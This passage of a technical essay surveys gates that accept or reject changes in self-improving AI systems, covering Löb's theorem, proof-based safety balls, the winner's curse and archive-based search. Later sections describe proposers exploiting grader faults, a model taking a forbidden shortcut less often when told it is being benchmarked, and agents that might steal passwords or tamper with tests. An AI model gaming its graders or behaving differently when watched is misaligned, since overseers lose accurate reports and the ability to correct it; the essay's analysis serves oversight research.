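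1. The successor will either take its own default action or take another action that it has proved to be at least as good. The agent can establish this by reading the successor's code.
2. If the successor takes its default action, the result is obviously no worse than the default.
3. If it takes another action, there is a proof that the action is at least as good, so the action really is at least as good.
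4. Either way, the successor does at least as well as its default, which is at least as good as the agent's own.

Step 3 fails. It assumes that whatever the system proves about the successor's actions is true. The agent can't predict which action the successor will choose, so it needs this assumption for all of them. By Löb's theorem, the system could prove this assumption only if it already proved that every possible action, including the disastrous ones, is at least as good as the default. The agent therefore has no proof, and it rejects a successor that may be an exact copy of itself.

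Adding the missing assumption as an axiom makes things worse. The system could then prove its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent, and an inconsistent system can prove anything. The gate would then accept any change, where before it rejected even obviously good successors.

Fallenstein and Soares give an example of the harm, which they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that waiting is fine, because its next version will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. An agent that can't trust its successor's proofs presses the button now, so any way around the obstacle must not reintroduce the paradox.

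A Gödel machine runs into the obstacle whenever it considers a successor with the same axioms. It also can't prove that a particular rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged, because it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, a machine that carried on could "prove" any rewrite useful and might happen to adopt the best one possible. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem still holds, but it assumes from outside the system that the axioms are consistent, and it covers only rewrites for which a proof exists.

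The obstacle doesn't affect every gate that uses proofs. An agent avoids it if it can work out exactly what its successor will do in each situation and check those actions one by one, although a more capable successor will usually find actions that the agent couldn't have predicted. A gate that checks candidates but never replaces itself also avoids the obstacle, but it never improves, and the people who run it have to trust its proof system on other grounds, as mathematicians do.

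### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution is for each successor to use a weaker proof system. If T0 is standard set theory, T1 adds the axiom that whatever T0 proves is true, T2 adds the same axiom about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6. After seven rewrites, the latest successor uses T0 and can't justify another rewrite in the same way. Starting with a stronger system only postpones this. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* points out that the restriction looks just as serious for a person who wants to prove that an AI system's conclusions will be true.

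Fallenstein and Soares also describe an endless sequence of proof systems in which each one can trust the next. The sequence allows any number of rewrites, but the trust extends only to claims that something holds at every moment and that a computer can check moment by moment, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by time t". The trust doesn't cover "someone will eventually press the button", because no finite wait could disprove it. Such a system is better suited to ruling out disasters than to guaranteeing success, although Fallenstein and Soares extend it to total reward when later rewards count for less and less.

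Another option is to replace proof with probability. Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use this to prove that certain agents that maximize expected utility never strictly prefer to modify themselves. The proof assumes that the environment rewards agents only for what they do, not for how they decide. It also assumes that if one overall plan is at least as good as another, each of its separate actions looks at least as good too. Demski and colleagues call the second assumption "bold and unjustifiable", and they present all their results as sketches. Their result also shows only that an agent has no reason to change itself, while a gate has to recognize when a different version would be better. An earlier probabilistic system ran into the procrastination paradox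 in almost its original form.

### Bounded risk and unbounded benefit

A less demanding gate requires proof only that a change is safe. Scrivens argues that self-improving systems need such proofs, because gates that only predict whether a change is safe can't keep working indefinitely.

Scrivens studies a system that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, and a gate that accepts or rejects each change. The gate's risk at each step is its chance of accepting an unsafe change, and its benefit is its chance of accepting a safe one. Scrivens wants the total risk over an endless run to be finite, which leaves a real chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change. Scrivens also wants the total benefit to be infinite, which rules out a gate that rejects everything.

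A gate that predicts safety looks at some measured features of each change. Scrivens assumes that the features overlap, so that any set of values a safe change can produce, an unsafe one can produce too. It follows that

benefit ≤ C × risk^β

where β is between 0 and 1, and C depends on how different the safe and unsafe changes look. For the bell curves in the 1,000-candidate example, which are one standard deviation apart, one valid choice is β = 2/3 and C = 2.72. At a risk of 0.1%, the benefit is then at most 2.7%. The best possible rule achieves 1.8%.

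As the gate lowers its risk to keep the total finite, its benefit must also fall. Suppose the risk at step n is 1/[n(n + 1)], so the total is 1. Even if every candidate were safe, the best gate would accept fewer than five on average, however long it ran.

This impossibility depends on how fast the risk falls. Scrivens proves it for risks that shrink at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. At a slower rate, such as 1/(n × ln² n), the total risk is still finite, but the best gate can keep accepting safe changes forever. The main proof also assumes that the mix of candidates stays the same over time, that the safe and unsafe distributions aren't too different, and that parameters can take any value instead of a limited set. If those distributions didn't overlap, a gate could separate safe from unsafe changes perfectly.

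### A ceiling of 87 in a million

Scrivens has a more general result for runs of fixed length. A gate with a total risk of B over N candidates does best to spread the risk evenly, because each extra bit of risk on the same candidate buys less benefit. The most it can achieve is

N × (benefit at a risk of B/N)

With a million candidates and a total risk of 1, the risk per candidate is one in a million. For bell curves one standard deviation apart, this takes a threshold of about 4.75. A good change has a 0.0087% chance of scoring that high, so the gate accepts about 87 of every million good candidates. If 20% of the million candidates were good, it would accept on average about 17 good ones and 0.8 bad ones.

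Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 acceptances for a gate that uses proofs. The ceiling is correct, but it assumes that the evidence about each candidate never improves. When the evidence comes from test questions, it can be improved by using more questions. The table uses the earlier prompt-edit example, where an improvement of about seven points equals one standard error on 40 questions. The total risk is 1 in every row.

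| Good candidates | Accepted with 40 questions each | With 160 questions | With 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 37 | 99.6 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 428 | 9,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 2,950 | 597,000 |

With 1,000 questions per candidate, an ordinary statistical gate accepts more good changes than Scrivens gives for proofs. As with a shared error budget, the gate could also meet both of Scrivens's aims over an endless run if the number of questions grew slowly. If the risk for the nth candidate is 1/[n(n + 1)], the gate needs about 2,000 questions at the millionth candidate to accept half of all improvements of this size. These figures assume that each candidate gets new questions and that errors follow a bell curve far into the tails.

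Scrivens assumes instead that a full safety test takes too many resources to run on every candidate. The ceiling is therefore best read as a limit on low-resource gates that always check the same features. Combining several such gates doesn't help, because the combination still checks only those features.

### A ball around a safe version

Scrivens's alternative starts from a version that has passed a full safety test and accepts any change that is small enough. The safety margin, m, is how far this version's behavior is from breaking the safety rule. The Lipschitz constant, L, is the most that behavior can change for each unit of change in the parameters. The gate accepts every candidate whose distance from the safe version is less than

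r = m / L

These candidates form a ball of radius r. A candidate inside it changes the behavior by less than L × r, which equals m, so it can't break the rule. Measuring a candidate's distance from the center takes almost no time.

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested this on a neural network with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot past obstacles. The margin was 0.326 and the estimated constant was 44.6, so the radius was 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 proposed changes. All of them were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done equally well. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a full simulation.

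The proposals were also about 30 times smaller than those Scrivens gave the predictive gates. Random changes of the larger size typically move the network 0.155 from its starting point, which is 21 times the ball's radius. In a direct comparison on changes of that size, the ball accepted none. The figure of 500,000 acceptances in a million assumes changes small enough for half of them to fall inside the ball, so comparing it with the 87 would wrongly treat both gates as having the same candidates.

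Scrivens tried 18 predictive gates on the robot, and all of them failed. One accepted 42% of safe changes and 37% of unsafe ones, so its features carried very little information. In three other simulated systems, the average scores of safe and unsafe changes were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart. Most of the gates also kept a fixed threshold, so the total risk grows forever regardless of the evidence. When Scrivens let two other methods run the full safety test, neither accepted an unsafe change in 200 steps, and they accepted 37 and 78 safe changes respectively.

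The ball is also a rule that accepts or rejects candidates based on a measurement. The impossibility doesn't apply to it because it uses all the parameters, and the parameter space contains a region with no unsafe candidates. Under the overlap assumption, a predictive gate's features contain no such region. The proof shows where the region is, which a gate can't learn from examples alone.

Because one ball is so small, Scrivens chains several together. When the system nears the edge of one ball, it runs the full safety test on its current version and draws a new ball around it. On a simulated robot arm, a chain of ten balls let the system travel about 17 times the first radius and raised its average reward by 4.31 points, with no unsafe acceptances. After Scrivens added obstacles, one of five runs had six unsafe acceptances in 400 checks. The proof rules these out if its assumptions hold,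 so at least one assumption was false. The most likely one is the estimate of the Lipschitz constant, which Scrivens made by trying random changes and multiplying the largest effect by 2.5.

### Estimated constants in language models

Using an estimated constant makes the proof a statistical argument, because the random changes may have missed the direction in which behavior changes fastest. Scrivens also calculated provable constants for robot controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, and the gate made no errors with them. But for the largest controller, the provable constant was about 770 times the estimated one, which made the provable ball smaller by the same factor.

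The first language-model test used GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and allowed changes only to 147,456 parameters added to the model. Scrivens counted a version as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was less than twice the starting value of 16.3. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, as were 92 of 100 outside it. Scrivens reports that the gate accepted 35.2% of safe changes. This is 50 of the 142 safe changes, so the rate depends on how many changes Scrivens chose to sample inside and outside the ball.

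The estimated constant in this test was 0.168, which gives a radius of about 97. Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the size of the parameters, so the experiment didn't test the formula's boundary. Fifty clean trials are also consistent with an unsafe rate of up to about 6%. With a provable constant, a ball for a model of GPT-2's design has room for only about 3.5 training steps.

The larger experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, for 200 steps while changing about 1.26 million added parameters. The safety test was a set of ten prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The gate accepted 158 steps without a test because they fell inside a ball. The other 42 steps passed the full test and became the centers of new balls. This cut testing time from about 100 minutes to 21. Scrivens reports no detected safety violations, but a violation among the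 158 untested steps could have gone unnoticed.

Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts. The ball accepted 151 steps, and 20 of the 49 full tests failed. The final model also failed, with a score of 0.98. If the run had started from a safe version, used a valid constant and undone every failed step, it could not have ended with an unsafe model. The score may be part of the problem. It appears to be the share of prompts passed, which changes in jumps, so no Lipschitz constant can bound it.

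Scrivens acknowledges that the guarantee for language models depends on the estimates and that calculating provable constants at this scale is the main open problem. For now, these experiments support using the ball to reduce testing, but not to prove that a language model is safe.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property that was proved. The robot's guarantee applies to a fixed list of routes in a simulator, not to a new route or a real robot with a worn wheel. GPT-2's perplexity could stay below the limit while the model became more willing to give dangerous advice. Statistical tests have the same weakness when the test questions differ from real use, but people can forget this more easily when a result is called a proof.

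A proof of safety also doesn't show that a change is useful. The ball accepts every small change, including those that do nothing or slightly lower performance, so it can falsely accept many changes. A system could use the ball to enforce a fixed limit on the risk of disaster and a statistical test to decide whether a change is worth having.

This works best when good changes are small or touch only part of the system. In the 240-parameter robot controller, the safe radius was 37 times larger for changes only to the settings that control how quickly its artificial neurons respond. Large changes, such as a new architecture or a model trained from scratch, fall outside any safe radius around the old version, so the gate would reject them even if they were improvements.

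## When candidates are chosen because they score well

It is rarely possible to prove that a learning system has improved, so most gates have to rely on test scores. Gates accept candidates with high scores, and a high score is more likely than an average one to be partly due to good luck. The scores of accepted candidates therefore tend to overstate their value. This effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse, can occur even if the test is unbiased for each candidate individually.

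### The best of several noisy scores

Suppose a proposer submits four edits that have no effect, and each measured gain has an independent error with a standard deviation of 7 points, roughly the same as on the 40-question test. Each edit's measured gain is zero on average, but the highest of the four is about 7 points on average. With 16 such edits, the highest is about 12 points on average.

In practice the errors are partly shared, because the gate compares every edit with the same incumbent on the same questions. If the incumbent scored low by chance, all four edits look good. Hu and Tang found that all candidates in a round shared roughly half of the error variance, which lowers the figure for the best of four to about 5 points.

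When edits differ in quality, part of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. In Hu and Tang's model, that fraction is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the true effects and e here includes only the error that the candidates don't share. If both are 5 points, half of the lead is real. If s is 2 points and e is still 5, only about 14% is. In their tests with 16 questions, the real fraction ranged from 1% to 51%, depending on the model and task.

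The curse can also affect a single candidate, because the gate only keeps it if it passes. Take an edit that truly lowers accuracy by one standard error, or 7 points. Greedy acceptance adopts it only if luck adds more than 7 points, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases the average error is

φ(1) / (1 − Φ(1)) ≈ 1.53 standard errors

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of the curve below a given point. The accepted edit therefore appears to gain about 4 points on average while it actually loses 7, an overstatement of nearly 11 points.

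A stricter gate would accept this edit less often, but its score would be even more misleading when it passed. If the gate required a measured gain of 7 points, noise would have to raise the edit's score by at least 14 points. That would happen only 2.3% of the time, and when it did, the score would overstate the edit's effect by about 17 points on average. A high threshold therefore doesn't make the scores of accepted candidates reliable estimates of their true effects.

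### Using the same questions again

A 5% error rate applies to one candidate that the proposer chose before seeing any results from the test questions. Picking the best of four before testing already breaks this condition. If the four tests are independent and no edit helps, the chance that at least one passes is 18.5%.

Reusing the questions can do much more damage. Suppose a test has 40 yes-or-no questions, and the agent answers from a fixed list of guesses that gets 20 right. The proposer can't see the correct answers, but it sees every candidate's score. It submits 40 candidates, each with a different guess changed, and a strict gate rejects them all. But the proposer can tell from the scores which 20 changes helped. It combines them in the next candidate, which gets every question right, with 20 wins and no losses. Two equally good versions would produce that record about once in a million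 tries, so practically any statistical gate would accept the candidate, even though the agent is still right only half the time on new questions.

The calculation fails because it treats each question as a fair coin toss for a useless candidate, and the results were no longer random once the proposer had used earlier scores. Real proposers learn less from each round, but they can also drift towards candidates that suit a particular set of questions. A larger set only postpones the problem, as ZayxShawn points out, because the number of comparisons keeps growing as the run continues. Drawing new questions every round avoids the problem, but few agents have a steady supply of questions with known answers.

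One response is to limit what the proposer learns. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a "reusable holdout", a set of test data that the proposer can query only through a program. The program compares a candidate's score on training data, which the proposer may study freely, with its score on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. Each of these noisy answers uses up part of a fixed budget, and the program stops answering when the budget runs out. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows with the square of the holdout's size.

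*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a simpler method for machine learning competitions, where teams submit many entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The method shows a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, explains that the guarantee covers only the best score so far, not every entry's score. With a margin of 5 points, the proposer above would learn nothing from changing one guess at a time, since each change moves the score by only 2.5 points. The displayed score could also rise at most ten times between 50% and 100%, so the leaderboard's whole history contains little information about the questions.

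A gate that has a margin and reports only its verdicts works in much the same way. Neither method makes small improvements easier to detect with 40 questions, and the Ladder's margin hides some of them.

### A pre-registered study

Hu and Tang measured how much this matters when a language model rewrites its own instructions. They wrote down their hypotheses and design before the first run, which makes it harder to choose a favorable analysis afterwards. However, they didn't finish the analysis program until ten minutes after the runs began.

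The study used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types by the answer they require), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics). Each run started from a one-sentence instruction and lasted 20 rounds. In each round the model received four of its mistakes on a separate set of questions and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The gate used the same 16, 64 or 256 questions throughout the run, and the study measured true accuracy on another 600. Every combination of setting and gate had eight runs with different random seeds.

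These are the results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points. "Excess" is the final score on the gate's questions minus accuracy on the 600 held-out questions.

| Setting | True gain, 16 questions | Excess, 16 questions | True gain, 256 questions | Excess, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
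| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the 16-question score rose by 12.5 points during the run while true accuracy stayed about the same, so anyone watching only the gate's scores would have thought accuracy was steadily improving.

More questions led to larger true gains on TREC but not clearly on GSM8K. Hu and Tang had also expected greedy acceptance to lower accuracy on Banking77, as it had in their earlier trial runs, but the average loss of 0.6 points was within the noise. This weakens ZayxShawn's finding that greedy acceptance damages the smallest agents.

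GEPA, an established prompt optimizer that evolves instructions and returns the one with the best validation score, also overstated its gains. Starting from a strong program and using 16 validation questions, it showed a gain of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points, respectively.

A small separate test removes the bias from the reported gain. In runs with 16 questions, this test scored the first and current instructions on 64 questions that the gate never used. It reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points and required 128 extra answers, a tenth of the number used to score candidates. The remaining error is still about as large as the average true gain in those runs, so confirming a small improvement would take several hundred questions.

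### Stricter rules over whole runs

Because greedy acceptance is so prone to error, a stricter gate should do better. Hu and Tang tried three. The first accepted the best of the four candidates only if its wins and losses against the incumbent passed a significance test at the 5% level. The second, a Bayes gate, estimated each candidate's true gain, using pilot runs as evidence of how good proposals usually are. The third, "select-then-confirm", picked the best candidate on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half.

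The table shows how many points of true accuracy each rule finished above or below greedy acceptance, with 16 questions.

| Setting | Significance test | Bayes gate | Select-then-confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | −7.4 | −1.3 | +2.1 |
| TREC, 7 billion | −12.3 | −2.5 | −6.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | +0.6 | +1.1 | −1.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | −1.5 | −5.7 | −0.4 |
| Average | −5.2 | −2.1 | −1.6 |

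None of the rules beat greedy acceptance on average. The 95% interval for the Bayes gate runs from 4.3 points worse to 0.1 points better, so it is unlikely to give a worthwhile benefit in these settings. Its result on GSM8K may be unusually poor because the pilot estimate there came from a single run. With 64 questions, all three rules still averaged about one or two points below greedy acceptance.

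The significance test lost so much because a candidate can hardly ever pass it on 16 questions. Even with no losses, a candidate needs five wins, a measured gain of 31 points. The test accepted three edits in 32 runs, none of them harmful. Greedy acceptance adopted 69 edits in its 32 runs. Of these, 19 lowered accuracy on the held-out questions, but the other 50 more than made up for it on TREC.

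A gate that demands strong evidence from the start can also miss the early rounds, when good edits are common. In most settings on TREC, at least three quarters of the first rewrites of the one-sentence instruction improved it, while later rewrites usually made it worse. For the Qwen2.5 models, 38% to 54% of greedy acceptance's final gain came in the first round.

The rules did better when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on newly drawn questions. With 16 questions, the average greedy decision lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average PACE decision raised it by 0.02. Also with 16 questions, the Bayes gate did 0.77 points better than greedy acceptance in the settings where Hu and Tang could compare the two. With 128 questions, greedy acceptance raised accuracy by 0.50 points per decision and PACE by 0.43.

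This advantage disappears over whole runs, possibly because greedy acceptance becomes stricter by itself when it reuses questions. Suppose a version with a true accuracy of 50% scores 60% by luck and becomes the incumbent. An edit with a true accuracy of 54% will probably lose to it on the same questions unless it is just as lucky. Hu and Tang call this "lock-in". It blocks some improvements, but also many harmful edits that would otherwise pass by chance.

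In three runs on TREC using 64 questions, greedy acceptance with new questions every round adopted 33 edits, compared with 16 when questions were reused. Its final gain was smaller, at 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Reuse may therefore have helped greedy acceptance, even though it ruined the scores as a record of progress. This is only weak evidence for lock-in, because there were so few runs and the proposer saw mistakes from the gate's own questions.

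### Why the studies seem to disagree

Both ZayxShawn and Gao and colleagues reported favorable results for their strict gates, PACE and TRUST, in experiments that differ from Hu and Tang's in several ways.

| | PACE | TRUST | Hu and Tang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvements available | One large planted improvement, or none | Several deliberate weaknesses to repair | Whatever the model's rewrites achieved |
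| Questions per decision | The same 40 | Up to 40 from a pool of 200 | The same 16 or 64 |
| Candidates the proposer offers per round | One | One | Four |
| Main result | Fewer false acceptances | Fewer false acceptances, slightly higher gain | No higher gain |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring success differently. PACE, TRUST, and Hu and Tang's significance test all clearly reduced false acceptances. The favorable results are much weaker for final accuracy. PACE had no clear lead over greedy acceptance in ZayxShawn's runs with a planted improvement, and it finished slightly behind on average in Gao and colleagues' comparison.

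TRUST's average lead of 1.2 points came entirely from HotpotQA, where it was ahead by 3.7 and 7.1 points with the two models. Across the other four settings, it trailed by an average of 0.9 points.

The planted improvement also made PACE's task easier because it was large enough for PACE to find in every run, even with only 20 questions. In Hu and Tang's pilot runs on TREC, the average first rewrite gained 5 to 7 points. A gate that needs eight more wins than losses will almost always find an improvement as large as the planted one, but almost never one of 5 to 7 points. This is probably the main reason strictness seemed to do so little harm in ZayxShawn's experiments.

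Reusing questions can't explain the difference between PACE and Hu and Tang's whole runs, because both kept the same questions throughout. It may matter for TRUST, which samples from a larger pool each round. An incumbent with a lucky score is then less protected from replacement, so greedy acceptance would keep adopting harmful edits for longer. That would make it a weaker baseline for TRUST than it was in Hu and Tang's study, though nobody has tested this directly.

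The number of candidates is a less convincing explanation. Greedy acceptance is more likely to find a useless edit with a lucky score when there are four useless edits instead of one, which should have made it look worse in Hu and Tang's study. But four edits also offer more chances of a real improvement, and real improvements were common early in the TREC runs.

SAGE is harder to reconcile with the negative result because it finished ahead of greedy acceptance in every setting. Unlike Hu and Tang's rules, it also limits how many solved problems an edit may break. Its results suggest that a stricter gate can raise final accuracy when it checks for damage that the average score hides. The evidence so far suggests that a gate that only requires a larger or more certain average gain accepts fewer harmful edits, but not that it produces a better final system.

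### When the proposer finds faults in the test

All the errors so far come from luck, and more questions reduce them. A test can also be wrong in the same way every time. Suppose the grader for the mathematics agent marks a response correct if the right number appears anywhere in it. Whether the test has 40 questions or 40,000, an edit instructing the agent to list every number it considered will raise its score without helping it solve more problems.

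For example, out of 1,000 edits, 200 might have a true gain of 7 points, 10 might exploit the grader for a false gain of 20 points, and the other 790 might do nothing. The standard error is 7 points with 40 questions and 3.5 points with 160.

| Questions | Measured gain required | Improvements accepted | Useless edits accepted | Exploits accepted | Exploits among all accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
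| 40 | 7 points | 100 | 125 | 9.7 | 4% |
| 40 | 14 points | 32 | 18 | 8.0 | 14% |
| 40 | 21 points | 5 | 1 | 4.4 | 44% |
| 160 | 7 points | 100 | 18 | 10.0 | 8% |

Using four times as many questions removes most of the lucky edits but none of the exploits. Raising the threshold removes lucky edits and real improvements much faster than exploits, because few edits other than exploits can gain 21 points. The effect resembles that of heavy-tailed errors.

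So far the share of exploits among the proposals has stayed fixed, but a proposer that learns from the gate's verdicts will produce more of whatever passes. With the lowest threshold, about one accepted edit in 24 is an exploit, so the proposer has little incentive to look for them. With the highest threshold, nearly half of accepted edits are exploits, and a proposer that imitates its past successes will soon submit many more. The precision operators measured at the start then no longer applies, and raising the threshold further makes the problem worse.

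Repeating a test can hide this kind of error. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) gives the example of an automated judge that wrongly passed four attempts at the same task. Treating the attempts as independent put the upper limit on its false acceptance rate at about 20%, but counting tasks instead of attempts put it near 37%. Even with no observed mistakes, a judge must be tested on about 59 separate tasks where it should reject the attempt before anyone can conclude that it wrongly passes at most 5% of such cases. The tasks must also be varied enough to reveal its faults.

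A different kind of check, such as having a person read a sample of the accepted edits, can catch these faults, but a statistical gate can't supply one by itself. ZayxShawn acknowledges that PACE can't detect anything its questions don't measure, including improvements.

### Models that recognize a test

When the candidate is an AI model, its behavior may depend on whether it believes it is being tested, which is another error that more trials don't correct. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, reports that models often recognize an evaluation and speculate about its purpose. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns more generally that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

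*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a couple of days' work on a single task, and the post calls them very tentative. If they hold, a gate that allows the shortcut in at most 10% of attempts would accept Fable 5.2 if the prompt included that line and reject it otherwise.

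A test can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation improved its results a great deal, while telling it a wrong purpose made them much worse. A gate could therefore reject a model that behaves well in real use if the model misunderstood the test. Comparing test results with records of real use can show whether a particular test overrates or underrates a model, but those records exist only after someone has let the model do real work.

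## What strictness costs over a long search

When a gate rejects a candidate, the search loses both the candidate and whatever the proposer might have built on it. Testing the candidate also uses up questions that could have been used to test others. A table of individual decisions shows neither loss. Both may help explain why Hu and Tang's stricter gates blocked harmful edits without producing better final systems.

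### Changes that pay off later

Suppose an agent needs two edits to gain 10 points. The first adds a search tool, which lowers accuracy by 2 points because the agent uses it badly. The second explains how to use the tool. If the proposer has a 1 in 20 chance of suggesting the right edit in each round, a search that keeps the first edit needs 40 rounds on average to make both. A gate that requires every change to raise the score will reject the first edit whenever it measures the loss correctly. Both edits then have to be in the same proposal, which takes about 400 rounds on average if their chances are independent.

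Researchers call a version like the one with the badly used tool a stepping stone. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a self-improving programming agent that stores old versions, including stepping stones, in an archive instead of keeping only the best one. It replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with test scores.

Each round starts with a version from the archive, called the parent. A second language model reads the records of a task the parent failed and suggests a new feature, which the parent then adds to its own code. The new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The chance of choosing a version as a parent is proportional to

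1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

A version that solves 50% of tasks and has no children is therefore about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves 20%. After nine children, the stronger version has lost nearly all of that advantage, so the search spreads to other versions.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran three altered versions.

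| Search | Best score on SWE-bench | Best score on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, but the program that makes the changes stays fixed | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The starting agent scored 20% and 14%, and the search without an archive barely improved on those scores. This search had almost no gate, because it moved on to any new version that could still edit code, and a bad change made all later work harder. Its result therefore isn't evidence against strict gates.

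The last row is closer to greedy acceptance because both build only on the best version so far. That variant finished 10 points behind the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points behind on Polyglot. On SWE-bench, two ancestors of the full system's best agent scored below their own parents, and a greedy gate would have rejected both. The lower scores may have been due to chance in testing, but rejecting those versions would still have ended that path.

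The main weakness of this evidence is the small number of runs. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The greedy search's 30% is well below that, but nobody knows how much its score would vary between runs. Repeats are slow, since a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

### Judging a version by its descendants

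A version with a high score isn't necessarily a good starting point for later versions. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch between how well agents score on programming tests and how much later modifications improve them. They measure a version's potential by combining the scores of its descendants.

For example, suppose version A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its three children solve 6, 7 and 7. Version B solves only 9, but its children solve 12, 13 and 14. Greedy acceptance would choose A. But A's clade has solved 32 of 80 tasks and B's has solved 48, so B looks like the better place to continue.

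According to the survey *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses what to expand by Thompson sampling. It draws a random success rate for each clade from the range that the results so far make plausible, then expands the clade with the highest draw. In the example, A's clade would be chosen about once in 200 draws. A clade with few results has a wide range, so it can still be chosen.

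The survey also describes a theorem showing that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. A real search has only estimates of that value, and a new version has no descendants to judge it by. It can get them only if the proposer is allowed to build on it, which a strict gate prevents.

### Keeping a version without using it

The search can keep a version to build on without giving it to users. Mistakes in these two decisions cause different losses, so the decisions can have different thresholds.

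Suppose keeping a useless version wastes a little computing time, a loss one-fiftieth the size of the gain from keeping a good stepping stone. By the earlier rule, L/(G + L), the search should keep any version with more than about a 2% chance of being useful. If giving users a bad version does nine times as much harm as a good one does good, the threshold for giving them a version is 90%. A single gate set at 90% would discard nearly all the stepping stones, and one set at 2% would let many bad versions reach users.

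The test for whether to use an agent should also have its own questions, because of the winner's curse. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both.

A low threshold for keeping versions is safe only if running them can't do much damage. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated environment with time limits. A version that steals passwords or tampers with the test should not stay in the search, since its descendants may inherit the fault.

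### Larger tests mean fewer candidates

Even a gate that never rejects a stepping stone can slow a search by testing each candidate too thoroughly. Halving the smallest gain a test can reliably detect requires four times as many questions, because the number needed rises with the inverse square of the gain. In Miller's example, detecting a gain of 3 points took 969 questions. Detecting 1.5 points would take about 3,900, so the questions needed to test 100 candidates for a 3-point gain would test only 25 for a 1.5-point gain. A shared error budget raises the number of questions further, because later candidates need stronger evidence.

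Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) asked in *A/B Testing* how a company should divide its users among tests of new ideas. An A/B test shows the new version to some users and the old one to others. The best division depends on whether most of the value comes from ordinary improvements or from a few very large ones.

A hypothetical website with 6.4 million visitors available for testing shows why. A test on 40,000 of them measures a change's effect on yearly profit with a standard error of $70,000. In the first case, 20% of proposed changes gain $50,000 each and the rest lose $50,000 each. In the second, 1% gain $1 million each and the rest lose $50,000 each. In both cases, the possible gain averages $10,000 per proposal, and the site adopts a change when its expected effect is positive.

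| Visitors per test | Changes tested | Total gain, ordinary improvements | Total gain, rare large successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 640 | $90,000 | $6.4 million |
| 40,000 | 160 | $340,000 | $1.6 million |
| 160,000 | 40 | $290,000 | $400,000 |
| 640,000 | 10 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

When improvements are ordinary, very small tests waste visitors because their results are rarely strong enough to justify a change, and very large tests waste them by measuring a few changes more precisely than necessary. When the value comes from rare large successes, even the smallest test detects them almost every time, so the site should test as many ideas as it can.

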